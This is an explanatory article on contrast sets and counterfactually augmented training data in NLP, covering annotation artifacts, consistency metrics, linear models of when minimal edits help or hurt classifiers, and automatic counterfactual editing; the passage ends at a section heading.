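# Training on contrast sets: minimally edited text and images as data for robust classifiers

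## What is a contrast set, and what was it built to measure?

A contrast set is a small group of test examples for a machine-learning model. It consists of one ordinary example and a few slightly altered copies, each with its own correct answer. Most of the alterations are just large enough to change the correct answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) described the idea in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* and built contrast sets for ten datasets in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. They intended the sets for testing, but other researchers have since trained models on similarly edited text, images and, in 2026, robot trials.

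### Why an ordinary test score can mislead

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, a sentiment classifier labels a film review "positive" or "negative". We can picture the possible inputs as points on a sheet of paper, with similar inputs close together. The classifier divides the sheet into labeled regions, and the lines where regions with different labels meet are its decision boundary. The task also has a correct boundary, which follows from what the task means. A good classifier's boundary runs close to the correct one.

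Researchers usually test whether a model can do a task by setting aside a random part of a large labeled dataset, training on the rest, and reporting the share of the set-aside examples that the model gets right. Such a test set is "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed) with the training data, meaning both come from the same source in the same way. The score is a fair estimate of how the model will do on more examples from that source. It is a poorer guide to whether the model can do the task, because any accidental regularity in the dataset appears in both parts, and a model can raise its score by learning that regularity.

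The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) is the standard example. Crowd workers read a photo caption, called the premise, and wrote three new sentences, called hypotheses: one that must be true given the premise (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one that cannot be true (contradiction). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The classifier had no premise to infer from, yet it chose the correct label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label.

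It could do this because the workers tended to reuse certain words. A quick way to contradict a caption about some activity is to write that the person is sleeping. Many of the captions described dogs, so writing "cat" was an easy way to make a statement false. Gardner and colleagues point out that "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in SNLI's entailment examples, in either the training set or the test set. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) lists all three among the fifty words most strongly tied to contradiction. Some of the habits probably came from the instructions. The sample entailment in the workers' guidelines contained "animals" and "outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the best single-word clues to entailment.

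Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts. They tested how heavily stronger models relied on these artifacts by splitting the SNLI test set into examples that the premise-blind classifier got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"). The best of three inference models scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. Some of that gap may reflect a difference in difficulty, since a sentence that reveals its label is also likely to be simple.

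Deleting the offending examples may not help, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes "no" a sign that the answer is something other than contradiction. Collecting more data by the same procedure brings in more of the same patterns. Contrast sets were meant for this situation. Nobody can fill all the gaps in the dataset, so the tester fills them in at a few chosen places and checks what the model does there.

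### From minimal pairs to a definition

The idea of learning from near-identical examples is much older than NLP. Linguists use the term minimal pair for two words with different meanings that differ in a single sound, such as "bat" and "pat". The pair shows that speakers treat the difference between the two sounds as meaningful. In 2011 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test for machines, the Winograd schema challenge, on a similar principle. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Because the two versions differ by only one word, a program that relies on the sentence's overall wording will tend to give the same answer to both and get one wrong. Researchers later wrote similar challenge sets for machine translation, image captioning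 and other tasks.

Gardner and colleagues started from examples already in a test set instead of writing new ones, grouped the variations around each example, and scored the group as a unit. They also gave the practice a geometric definition. Call the original example the pivot, $x$. Let $d$ be some measure of distance between inputs and $\epsilon$ a small number. The local decision boundary around the pivot is the set of all nearby inputs with their correct labels:

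$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \epsilon\}$$

A contrast set is any sample of points from this neighborhood, usually chosen so that the new label $y'$ differs from the pivot's label $y$. A model is consistent on a set if it labels every member correctly, and its contrast consistency is the share of sets on which it is consistent. In the published scores, the pivot counts as a member.

For text, the definition is loose because there is no agreed measure of distance between two sentences. Gardner and colleagues did not try to supply one, and left experts to judge which changes were small and meaningful. Some of the edits change a single word, while others, especially in film reviews, rewrite several phrases.

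Their main illustration comes from NLVR2, a dataset in which the model receives two photographs and a sentence and must decide whether the sentence is true. In the pivot, the sentence correctly says that one image shows two chow dogs, alike in color and pose, facing each other. Four separate edits each make the sentence false. Three change only the sentence: "chow dogs" becomes "cats", "two" becomes "three", or "similarly-colored" becomes "differently-colored". The fourth keeps the sentence and replaces one photograph with a similar one. A model that only matched the word "dogs" to the presence of dogs would get the pivot and the "cats" version right, but it would miss the changes in number and color. An ordinary test set might contain few examples that reveal this failure.

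Part of any gap between accuracy and consistency arises because consistency requires the model to get every member of a set right. Suppose a model has no special weakness near the boundary and gets each member right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Its accuracy would be 90%, but its consistency on sets of four would be only $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$, or 66%. With five members, as in the dog example, it would be about 59%.

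### How the first sets were made, and how models did

The ten datasets cover sentiment, reading comprehension, the order of events, grammar and visual reasoning. NLP researchers who knew each dataset well, usually its creators, wrote the edits. Gardner and colleagues chose researchers over crowd workers because the researchers knew which abilities each dataset was supposed to test. They also kept models out of the process, because editors who watch a model's output tend to choose changes which that model gets wrong, and the resulting contrast set reflects the model's weaknesses rather than the task. They avoided automatic editing as well, since a program that can reliably move an example across the correct boundary would usually have to be able to do the task already.

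For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand examples. Grammar edits took longer, at 10 to 15 minutes a sentence, because the editor had to find a natural replacement phrase and then redo part of the grammatical analysis.

For each dataset, the team then took a model that was at or near the state of the art at the time, trained it on the original training data, and tested it on both the original test set and the edited examples. The table gives Gardner and colleagues' results in percent, with the largest drops first.

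| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions needing arithmetic or sorting over a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| UD English | Attaching prepositional phrases | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| NLVR2 | Judging a sentence about two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| ROPES | Applying a stated cause and effect to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
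| Quoref | Working out who or what a phrase refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MATRES | Order of two events | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Whether an argument is for or against a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |

Every model did worse on the edited examples, by about 5 to 26 points. The rows use different scoring rules and the sets differ in size, so ranking the tasks by these drops makes little sense.

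To check whether the edited examples were just harder or badly labeled, the researchers took at least 100 test examples from each of four datasets, with one edited version of each, and answered both themselves. The people who answered were not the ones who had written the edits. Human scores went from 94.3 to 93.9 on IMDb, from 91.5 to 90.3 on PERSPECTRUM, from 76.0 to 73.0 on ROPES, and from 95.2 to 88.4 on Quoref. The first three drops are small, but on Quoref human scores fell 6.8 points and the model's fell 15.1, so some of the model's loss there probably reflects harder questions.

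DROP and MC-TACO, which have the biggest drops, were not among the four. For DROP, there is some indirect evidence that extra difficulty was not the main cause of the drop. Its editors deliberately made some questions harder by adding reasoning steps, and the model scored 67.5 on these. It scored 47.3 on edits that only rearranged the order of events.

### How much of the low consistency is arithmetic?

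On some datasets, accuracy alone explains much of a model's low consistency. On IMDb, the model's accuracy was 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones. If its success on a review were independent of its success on the edited version, its consistency would be the product of the two, 79%. Its actual consistency was 77.8%. NLVR2 has about two edits for each original example, and the same calculation gives about 29%, against an actual 30.1%. On both datasets, the main finding is the fall in accuracy on edited examples, and the consistency figure adds little to it.

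Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, worked this out properly for sets of two. Take $n$ pairs, and a model that gets $a$ of the $2n$ examples right. If those correct answers fell at random among the examples, the probability of exactly $c$ complete pairs would be

$$P(c \mid a) = \frac{\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}\,2^{\,a-2c}}{\binom{2n}{a}}$$

The denominator counts all the ways to place $a$ correct answers. In the numerator, the first factor counts the ways to choose the complete pairs, the second counts the ways to choose which remaining pairs have exactly one correct answer, and the power of two counts the ways to choose which answer is correct in each of those pairs. Summing these probabilities for every value up to the model's actual number of complete pairs gives a score called relative consistency. A score near 100% means that a random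 arrangement of the same number of correct answers would almost never produce more complete pairs, and a score near zero means that it almost always would.

They give an example with 100 pairs. One model gets 130 of the 200 answers right and completes 45 pairs, while another gets 150 right and completes 55. The second is the better model to use. But if the same numbers of right answers were placed at random, the first would complete about 42 pairs and the second about 56. Their relative consistencies are 93.0% and 37.1%, so there is better evidence that the first model's training method makes a model treat neighboring examples coherently.

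Tasks with similar consistency can differ widely in relative consistency. In the 2020 results, ROPES and the grammar task have nearly the same consistency, 17.6% and 17.3%, but relative consistency is 97.8% for ROPES and approximately zero for grammar. PERSPECTRUM and MC-TACO resemble ROPES, with relative consistency of 97.6% and 95.2%. The calculation assumes that all examples are equally difficult, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is false in practice. However, it is hard to attribute a value near zero to that assumption, and the cause of the grammar result is known.

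The grammar task was to decide which word a prepositional phrase modifies. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase modifies "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it modifies "demanded". According to Gardner and colleagues, the parser in effect chose between the two words based on "demanded talks with", and almost never changed its choice because of what followed. Such a parser gets one member of each pair right and the other wrong, so its accuracy stays near one half while its consistency falls toward zero. The same parser design scores 95.7% on a standard grammar benchmark, which makes this the study's clearest example of a contrast set finding a failure that an ordinary test would miss.

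### How later models do on the same sets

The scores in the table come from models from 2020 or earlier and don't directly measure current ones. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues tested newer models on the same sets. They fine-tuned 19 models of up to 13 billion parameters, training each one further on a single task. The best score on the edited IMDb reviews was 95.7%, up from 84.2% and slightly above the 93.9% people scored. On BoolQ's edited questions, the best score was 79.3%, up from 71.1% but still 9.9 points below the same model's score on ordinary BoolQ questions.

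They also prompted Flan-T5-11B, which had already been trained on data from all of these tasks, with eight worked examples for each task. Its consistency was well above the 2020 figures on ROPES, Quoref, MC-TACO and IMDb, but it was high only on IMDb. On BoolQ and DROP, consistency did not rise as much as accuracy on ordinary examples. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering did not help on any dataset. Two newer models, Llama-2-13B and Tülu-2-13B, were less consistent on average than Flan-T5.

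*COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) included the BoolQ and IMDb contrast sets in a benchmark suite for the European Union's AI Act and ran it on twelve models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.90 over five robustness benchmarks, two of which were the contrast sets, and the much smaller Mistral-7B averaged 0.53. These scores are not comparable with the earlier results, because in this version the prompt gives the model the original question and its correct answer before the altered question, whose correct answer is always the opposite. A model could do well by reversing the answer it was given.

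The film review contrast set now looks more or less solved, and models had improved on the reading comprehension set without closing the gap by the end of 2023. Newer contrast sets that test different abilities can still be difficult. *Examining Consistency of Visual Commonsense Reasoning based on Person Grounding* (Kim, Kang and Lee, 2023) presents 159 pairs of questions about photographs of several people. The two questions in a pair ask about different people, so a different one of the four answers is correct for each. Six existing models completed between 20% and 25% of the pairs, while people completed 88%. In a separate trial with every reference to a particular person blanked out, the models still picked the right answer more than 40% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, so they could evidently do better than chance without knowing whom the question was about.

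### Changes that alter the answer and changes that do not

Under the original definition, an edit usually changes the label, but some of the first contrast sets include edits that preserve it. In one MATRES sentence, an officer followed a normal career path once NASA had picked her as an astronaut, and the model must identify which event came first. Moving the "once" clause to the front of the sentence preserves the label because the order of events stays the same. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order and changes the label. Later researchers have used "contrast set" for collections that include both kinds of edit. CondaQA, a 2022 dataset about negation, gives each passage one paraphrase of the negation and two edits that change the passage's meaning. Others separate the two kinds, as Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) do in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. They test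 "invariance" with changes that should make no difference and "equivariance" with changes that should. For equivariance, they used only the BoolQ edits that change the answer.

Whether the edits preserve or change the label matters because the two kinds expose opposite faults. A model that ignores every edit and repeats its answer to the pivot will, whenever that answer is right, score perfectly on label-preserving edits and fail every label-changing one. A model that overreacts to any change of wording does the opposite. A single "contrast set score" that combines both kinds of edit can hide either fault.

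An attacker makes an adversarial example by searching for a change that flips a particular model's output but not the correct label. Gardner and colleagues describe this as nearly the opposite of their own method, in which an editor alters the example so that the correct label changes, without guidance from a model.

In practice, automatic attacks on text often change the true label, which they are supposed to preserve. Gupta and colleagues examined five popular attacks on an inference dataset and found that for three of them, about 40% of the altered examples no longer had their original label, as judged by GPT-4 (which they estimate to be wrong 10 to 20% of the time). A model that changes its answer on such an example may well be correct. When they counted only attacks that kept the true label and got past a simple detector, one attack's success rate against GPT2-XL fell from 94.9% to 6%.

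### What a pass or a failure can establish

If a model misclassifies an edited example whose label is correct, its decision boundary is wrong near that pivot. A correct answer is weaker evidence that the boundary is right, because a contrast set samples only a handful of points from a neighborhood that nobody could label completely, and the boundary may be wrong between them. Gardner and colleagues therefore treat consistency as an upper bound on how well a model matches the correct boundary around the pivots.

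The same limit applies to other tests for artifacts, including the premise-blind classifier. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, illustrated this with an artificial version of SNLI. They made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. Each hypothesis then appears once with each label, so a classifier that sees only hypotheses can do no better than chance, and the dataset passes the test. Yet any model given the premise as well can get every example right by copying that one word.

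This is also why the 2020 study kept contrast sets out of training. Expert editors have habits, just as crowd workers do, such as using "before" to reverse two events or changing "two" to "three" to make a statement false. A model trained on their edits could learn those habits, and more edits by the same people would then be another i.i.d. test, with the weakness that contrast sets were meant to avoid. A good score on edits from the same source as the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the task, and a convincing test has to come from another source. Gardner and colleagues did not object to training on minimally different examples as such, and they cite several groups that had done it. One was Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton, who had crowd workers edit film reviews to reverse their sentiment and used the results as "counterfactually augmented"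 training data.

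## Why would training on small edits help, and when would it hurt?

In a collection of film reviews, the word "horror" may appear mostly in negative reviews and "romance" mostly in positive ones. A classifier trained on the collection will tend to use both words, although they only name genres. Suppose an editor then writes a second version of each review that reverses its opinion and changes nothing else. Every horror review now appears twice, once with each label, so the word "horror" no longer predicts either. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) describes this effect in real reviews. A simple word-based classifier trained on the originals ranked "horror" among its most negative words and "romance" among its most positive. Classifiers trained on both the originals and the edits gave such words little weight.

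The idea also applies to natural language inference datasets like SNLI, where a model can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes a method in which a language model edits only the premise, so the same hypothesis appears with different labels.

But the cancellation affects every word the editor leaves unchanged, including useful ones. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example whose premise mentions a lady's two children eating a pizza. The hypothesis that the two children are eating something is true, and an editor makes it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears with both labels, just as "horror" did. A classifier that learned from this pair alone would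 rely only on the verb, and it would miss a later edit that changed "two" to "three".

### A linear model of the trade-off

Joshi and He worked this out in a simple mathematical model. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and two groups of features. The robust features $x_r$ have the same relation to the label in every dataset. The spurious features $x_s$ go with the label in the training data but need not do so elsewhere. Both groups follow the label, with random Gaussian noise added:

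$$x_r = y\mu_r + \text{noise}, \qquad x_s = y\mu_s + \text{noise}$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ are the average feature values for the positive class. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and both averages are vectors of length 1, so the two groups are equally informative in training. Least-squares fitting then chooses weights $w$ that bring the weighted sum $w^T x$ as close as possible to $y$, in average squared distance. If we write $\mu$ for $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ joined into one vector, the solution with unlimited data is

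$$w = (I + \mu\mu^T)^{-1}\mu = \frac{\mu}{1 + \|\mu\|^2} = \frac{\mu}{3}$$

Nothing in the training data distinguishes the two groups of features, so the classifier gives both weights equal to one third of their means. A classifier that used only the robust features would give them weights of $\mu_r/2$ and give the rest zero.

Joshi and He measure a classifier's error as the average squared difference between its output and that of the robust classifier, on test data in which the spurious features are pure noise. Ordinary training gives an error of $1/6$. One third of this error comes from giving the robust features too little weight, and two thirds comes from responding to the spurious ones.

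Suppose an editor adds a copy of every example, moving the robust features to the average of the opposite class, a shift of $-2y\mu_r$, and flipping the label. In the copy, the robust features match the new label, but the spurious features still match the old one. The average product of $x_s$ and the label over each pair is therefore zero, so least squares gives the spurious features zero weight. The fitted classifier is exactly the robust one, with zero error, although nobody had to identify the spurious features.

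That result requires the editor to move all the robust features. Suppose that the editor moves only some of them, and let $a$ be the share of the squared length of $\mu_r$ that belongs to these. The robust features that stay put now agree with the label in the original and disagree with it in the copy, just as the spurious ones do, so they get zero weight too. The moved features, whose means we can call $\mu_{r1}$, get weights of $\mu_{r1}/(1+a)$, which is more than the $\mu_{r1}/2$ that the robust classifier gives them. The error is

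$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{a}{1+a} = \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

When the edits change a quarter of the robust signal, the error is 0.30, almost twice that of ordinary training. The two methods have the same error at $a = 0.5$, and when the edits change three quarters of the signal, the error falls to 0.07, less than half that of ordinary training.

Joshi and He give a different break-even point, $(1+\sqrt{13})/6$, or about 0.767, because one term of the proof in their appendix treats the edited and unedited robust features as uncorrelated. In their model, these features are independent once the label is known. But both depend on the label, so they are correlated across the whole test set, and another term of the same proof includes that correlation. The table shows how much omitting the correlation matters.

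| Share of robust signal edited | Error with the correlation | Error as printed | Error with ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

The paper's main claim still holds, because editing a small part of the robust signal is worse than not editing at all. But editing starts to help well before the published threshold.

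In *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied the same problem, which they call myopia, with a different linear classifier and a different measure, the angle between the learned weights and the robust ones. With the same unit noise and unit-length means, the cosine of that angle is $\sqrt{1/2}$ for ordinary data and $\sqrt{a}$ for edited data, so the two are also equal at $a = 0.5$ under their formula.

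If the spurious features' average has squared length $s$ instead of 1, the break-even in both approaches moves from one half to $1/(1+s)$. Editing a quarter of the robust signal is enough when the spurious signal is three times as strong as the robust one by this measure, but the editor has to cover three quarters when the spurious signal is a third as strong. If the spurious features point to the wrong label at test time, instead of turning into noise, the error of ordinary training rises from $1/6$ to $7/18$, and the break-even for equally strong signals falls to one eighth. So partial editing is most likely to hurt when the dataset's shortcuts are weak or mostly harmless in the new setting, and the task depends on many different clues.

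Edits that flip the spurious features and keep the label would avoid the problem, because the spurious weight drops to zero and every robust feature keeps its weight. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), a language model makes this kind of edit for a task that involves telling attorneys from paralegals, reversing or removing every sign of the person's gender. The researchers use such edits to set the strength of the gender shortcut in their training and test data, and again at test time as part of their method for removing the shortcut. The drawback is that someone has to know what the shortcut is, whereas label-changing edits require only that the editor understand the task.

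### Testing the prediction by type of edit

In real text nobody can list all the robust features, so Joshi and He used types of edit as a stand-in for them. They used linguistic rules to sort the SNLI edits that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had collected. A "lexical" edit swaps a few words for others of the same part of speech, such as replacing "swimming" with "running". A "resemantic" edit replaces a short phrase without affecting the grammar of the rest of the sentence. The other types insert words, delete words, change a quantity, or change a negation.

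They then trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 seed examples (the unedited originals) and their 700 edited versions. For comparison, they trained the same model on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. The table gives accuracy in percent on test pairs of each type, averaged over five training runs.

| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Resemantic | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
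|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Resemantic edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

The insertion results fit the theory best. Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by more than four points and lowered it on lexical edits by more than seven. It also helped with deletions, perhaps because a deletion reverses an insertion. Training on resemantic edits hurt accuracy much less, which Joshi and He attribute to the breadth of the category, since replacing a phrase covers many cases of replacing a word. However, the model trained on resemantic edits did slightly worse on those edits than the unedited baseline.

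These averages come from a single sample of training data, and the results differed when Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples in an appendix. On average, training on lexical or resemantic edits now beat training on unedited data on all six types of edit. Only training on insertions still did harm, scoring 71.1% on lexical edits against 75.1% for unedited data, and 57.8% on negation against 66.8%. The negation test set has only 80 examples, so the size of the drop on negation is uncertain. It appears that training on narrow edits can make a model worse at other kinds of change, as the theory predicts, but that many training sets with one type of edit are broad enough to avoid this.

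Results were similar on BoolQ, the dataset of yes-or-no questions. Models trained only on edited BoolQ questions did no better than guessing, so Joshi and He kept the full training set of 9,427 questions and replaced 683 of them with edits of one type. Negation edits raised accuracy on negation from 62.6% to 72.9%, but slightly lowered it on lexical edits (65.8% to 63.2%) and resemantic edits (69.0% to 66.7%). Lexical edits raised accuracy on every type, including from 69.0% to 80.8% on resemantic edits.

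If missing edit types are the problem, adding types should help even when the amount of data stays the same. Joshi and He tested this by starting with insertions and adding one type at a time, always with 1,400 training examples in total. They measured out-of-domain accuracy (the same task with data from a different source) on MNLI, a later inference dataset with text from many sources. Accuracy rose as they added types, and with all the types it was higher than with unedited SNLI data. That advantage disappeared in larger training sets, possibly because additional edits by the same workers mostly repeated the types already there.

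Adding ordinary examples can also keep a model using the robust features that editors miss. When Joshi and He used 7,000 SNLI examples, of which 10% were edits of a single type, most of the harm disappeared. The model trained with insertions scored 80.4% on lexical edits, against 79.9% for unedited data, and the largest shortfall for any type was 1.5 points. This is because most examples in the mixture still show the unedited robust features correlated with the label. The linear analysis by Fan and colleagues supports this explanation. At the break-even point, the weights from ordinary data and from edited data each have a cosine of 0.71 with the robust weights, while the best blend of the two reaches 0.82. The weights from ordinary data rely on spurious features and those from edited data ignore some robust ones, so blending them reduces both faults.

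Fan and colleagues also found that a sentiment model trained on edited reviews tended to fail on sentences with complicated structure. In one example, the reviewer called a film predictable but went on to praise its style and depth. The model trained on original reviews classified the sentence as positive with 99% confidence, while the model trained on edited reviews narrowly classified it as negative. Minimal edits mostly swap opinion words and leave sentence structure unchanged, so a clue like "but" would appear with both labels. These are only a few chosen cases, but they suggest what an unedited robust feature may look like in practice.

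### Editors can add shortcuts of their own

Training on edited examples can also hurt because of the words that editors add. In SNLI, hypotheses with "no", "not" or "n't" are already more likely to be contradictions. Joshi and He found that contradiction was even more common among such hypotheses once the edited examples were included, presumably because adding a negation is an easy way to make a sentence false. They then tested models on MNLI examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on unedited data and 55.7% after training on the same amount of edited data. On a second test, which adds an irrelevant phrase containing "not" to each hypothesis, accuracy was 57.5% with unedited data and 49.6% with edited data.

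The edits also strengthened another known shortcut. A hypothesis that takes nearly all its words from the premise is usually entailed, and this was true more often in the edited data than in the original. Joshi and He could not show that this made the models worse. On a challenge set of false hypotheses built from the premise's words, the models scored below 10% with or without edited training data, so their scores had little room to fall.

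In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner, Merrill and colleagues ask more generally when an edit removes the link between a word and a label. They start from a strict standard, the "competency problem", in which no single feature carries any information about the label by itself. With two labels, each word should therefore appear equally often with both. Even "amazing" should not count as evidence of a positive review, since a review can say a film is "not amazing" or use the word sarcastically.

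This standard is stricter than the linear model's. A word like "amazing" is a fairly reliable clue to opinion in reviews of films, restaurants and kitchen appliances, so someone who wants an accurate classifier has good reason to keep it. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues accept that the clue is useful for that purpose, but they want to measure and teach an understanding of language, which requires a model to work out how the word is used in its sentence.

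Biased data collection can be described as a process of rejection. A person draws examples from a perfectly balanced source but rejects each negative example that contains a certain word with probability $r$. Among the remaining examples that contain the word, the expected share with the positive label is $1/(2-r)$. With $r = 0.5$ that is two thirds, and collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce it.

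The next step is to edit randomly chosen examples from this biased set and relabel them by hand. Let $s$ be the probability that an edit changes the label, and let $e$ be the probability that the word is in the edited text because the editor put it there. Among edited examples that contain the word, the share with the positive label is

$$\frac{1 - r\,(s - es + e/2)}{2 - r}$$

This equals one half only if the original data were unbiased ($r = 0$), every appearance of the word is new ($e = 1$), or exactly half of the edits change the label ($s = 1/2$). The first case needs no fixing, and the second is hardly possible in real text. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues therefore advise editors to change the label in about half of their edits and preserve it in the rest.

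The formula describes only the edited examples, whereas counterfactually augmented training sets also include the originals. This difference resolves the apparent conflict with the linear model, in which every edit changes the label and the spurious features still lose their weight. If every edit changes the label, then for a word that the editor never touches, with $r = 0.5$ and $e = 0$, one third of the edited examples containing the word are positive, compared with two thirds of the originals. The two sets are equally biased in opposite directions, so the biases cancel when the sets are combined in equal amounts.

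The 2020 contrast sets, which Gardner, Merrill and colleagues used as test cases, fit this account. On BoolQ, the median $s$ across words was 0.43, and almost none of the words in the edited questions had a detectable link to the answer. On IMDb, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many links between words and labels as the originals, so a model trained only on the edited reviews would learn a different set of shortcuts in place of the original ones.

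The proof also assumes that the choice of which words to edit has nothing to do with whether the label changes. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues concede that human editors can't meet this condition, and they offer the result as a guideline rather than a guarantee. The negation results show how the condition fails. Editors add "not" to produce contradictions, so the word and the new label appear together. The advice is to count the words in the edited data and check for new patterns before training on it.

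Small edits may have another benefit, which the linear model leaves out because each of its features contributes separately to the answer. Suppose a text can contain or lack each of 30 words. That gives more than a billion possible combinations, so a random sample will almost never include two texts that differ in only one word. A rule that hardly ever changes its answer when one word changes can then fit the data perfectly, and learning methods that favor simple rules may learn it. An edited pair gives the model an example in which changing one word changes the answer. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues present this as an informal argument, since there is no agreed way to measure from a sample of real text how sensitive the answer is to such changes.

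### Do editors change the right words?

All these accounts assume that the words people edit are robust features. Kaushik and colleagues tested that assumption, starting from a different linear model, in which one feature causes the label and a second has no effect on it but shares a hidden cause with the first. If we measure the causal feature perfectly, least squares gives the other one zero weight. But with every coefficient and variance set to 1, adding noise of variance 1 to the causal feature moves the weights from 1 and 0 to 0.6 and 0.2, because the second feature now helps to reconstruct the first. Adding the same amount of noise to the second feature as well moves them to about 0.63 and 0.13.

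They suggest that a neural network's imperfect reading of a text acts like this noise and leads the network to rely on irrelevant words. Editing the causal feature directly breaks the connection between the label and the other feature, even when the measurement is noisy. They could test the model by scrambling words in the training data. If the model is right, scrambling the causal words should do particular harm in new domains, while scrambling the other words should do less harm there and might even help.

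For sentiment, Kaushik and colleagues substituted random words for either the words that human editors had changed or all the other words. They trained classifiers on the resulting text and tested them on film reviews and on Yelp reviews of businesses. The first classifier, a support vector machine (a simple model based on word counts), scored 87.8% on films and 79.9% on Yelp when trained without random replacements. Replacing the edited words lowered its score by about 11 points on films and 28.7 on Yelp. Replacing the other words lowered its score by about 10 points on films but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp, as predicted.

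BERT, a pretrained language model, did not show the same gain. Scrambling the edited words lowered its accuracy on Yelp by 31.4 points, but scrambling the other words also lowered it by 13.6. For inference, human annotators had marked the relevant words. Scrambling those words lowered BERT's accuracy on one part of MNLI from 75.6% to 53.3%, while scrambling the rest lowered it to 70.8%. This comparison is lopsided because Kaushik and colleagues kept only examples with at least ten marked words, and many of these had more marked words than unmarked ones.

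So the words that people choose to edit carry much of the signal that transfers to new domains. The predicted pattern did not appear when the researchers chose words by a model's attention weights or gradients instead. But BERT's losses could mean that the other words also carry some transferable signal, and partial editing does harm when they do. Another possible cause of the losses is that BERT learned from ordinary prose and can't easily use text full of random words.

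### When an automatic editor picks the wrong words

An automatic editor is more likely to change the wrong part of a text. Plyler and Chi (2025) found in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* that the damage depends on what the editor writes there. Suppose the task is to judge a beer's smell from a review that says the beer smells great and tastes fantastic. Because good smell and good taste often go together, the editor may mistakenly change the sentence about taste to "It tastes terrible" and switch the label to negative. A classifier trained on the edited review then learns that taste determines the label and smell does not.

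If the program instead replaces the taste sentence with "It smells terrible", the review contradicts itself. It is still a better training example, because the misleading taste sentence is gone and the review now correctly pairs a bad smell with a negative label. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of picking the wrong sentence and $\beta$ the probability that the replacement is about the right topic. In Plyler and Chi's analysis, the combined data keep a fraction $(1+\beta-\alpha)/2$ of the original link between smell and the label, and $(1-\beta+\alpha)/2$ of the link between taste and the label. If the program picks the wrong sentence 40% of the time and never writes about smell, the smell link keeps 30% of its strength and the taste link 70%. If its replacements are always about smell, the figures are 80% and 20%.

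Plyler and Chi turned this into a procedure. A model learns to pick the one sentence that best predicts the label, and the procedure replaces that sentence with one from a review with the opposite label. To keep the replacements on topic, it draws them from the reviews that the model classified correctly and most confidently. A new model then trains on both the originals and the edits, and the cycle repeats, settling within five rounds.

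They scored each model by how often it picked a sentence that human annotators had also marked as relevant. For the smell of beer, this rose from 56.0% with no editing to 77.8% after one round and 93.6% at the end. For the cleanliness of hotels, it rose only from 55.8% to 56.0%. Each figure is an average of three runs, which in some cases varied widely, and measures whether a model picks the right sentence, not how well it classifies reviews from a new source. In their analysis, the first model also has to be reasonably good, because if it picks the wrong sentence too often, each round of editing strengthens the wrong link and the process settles on the spurious feature.

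## How are contrasting texts generated and labelled?

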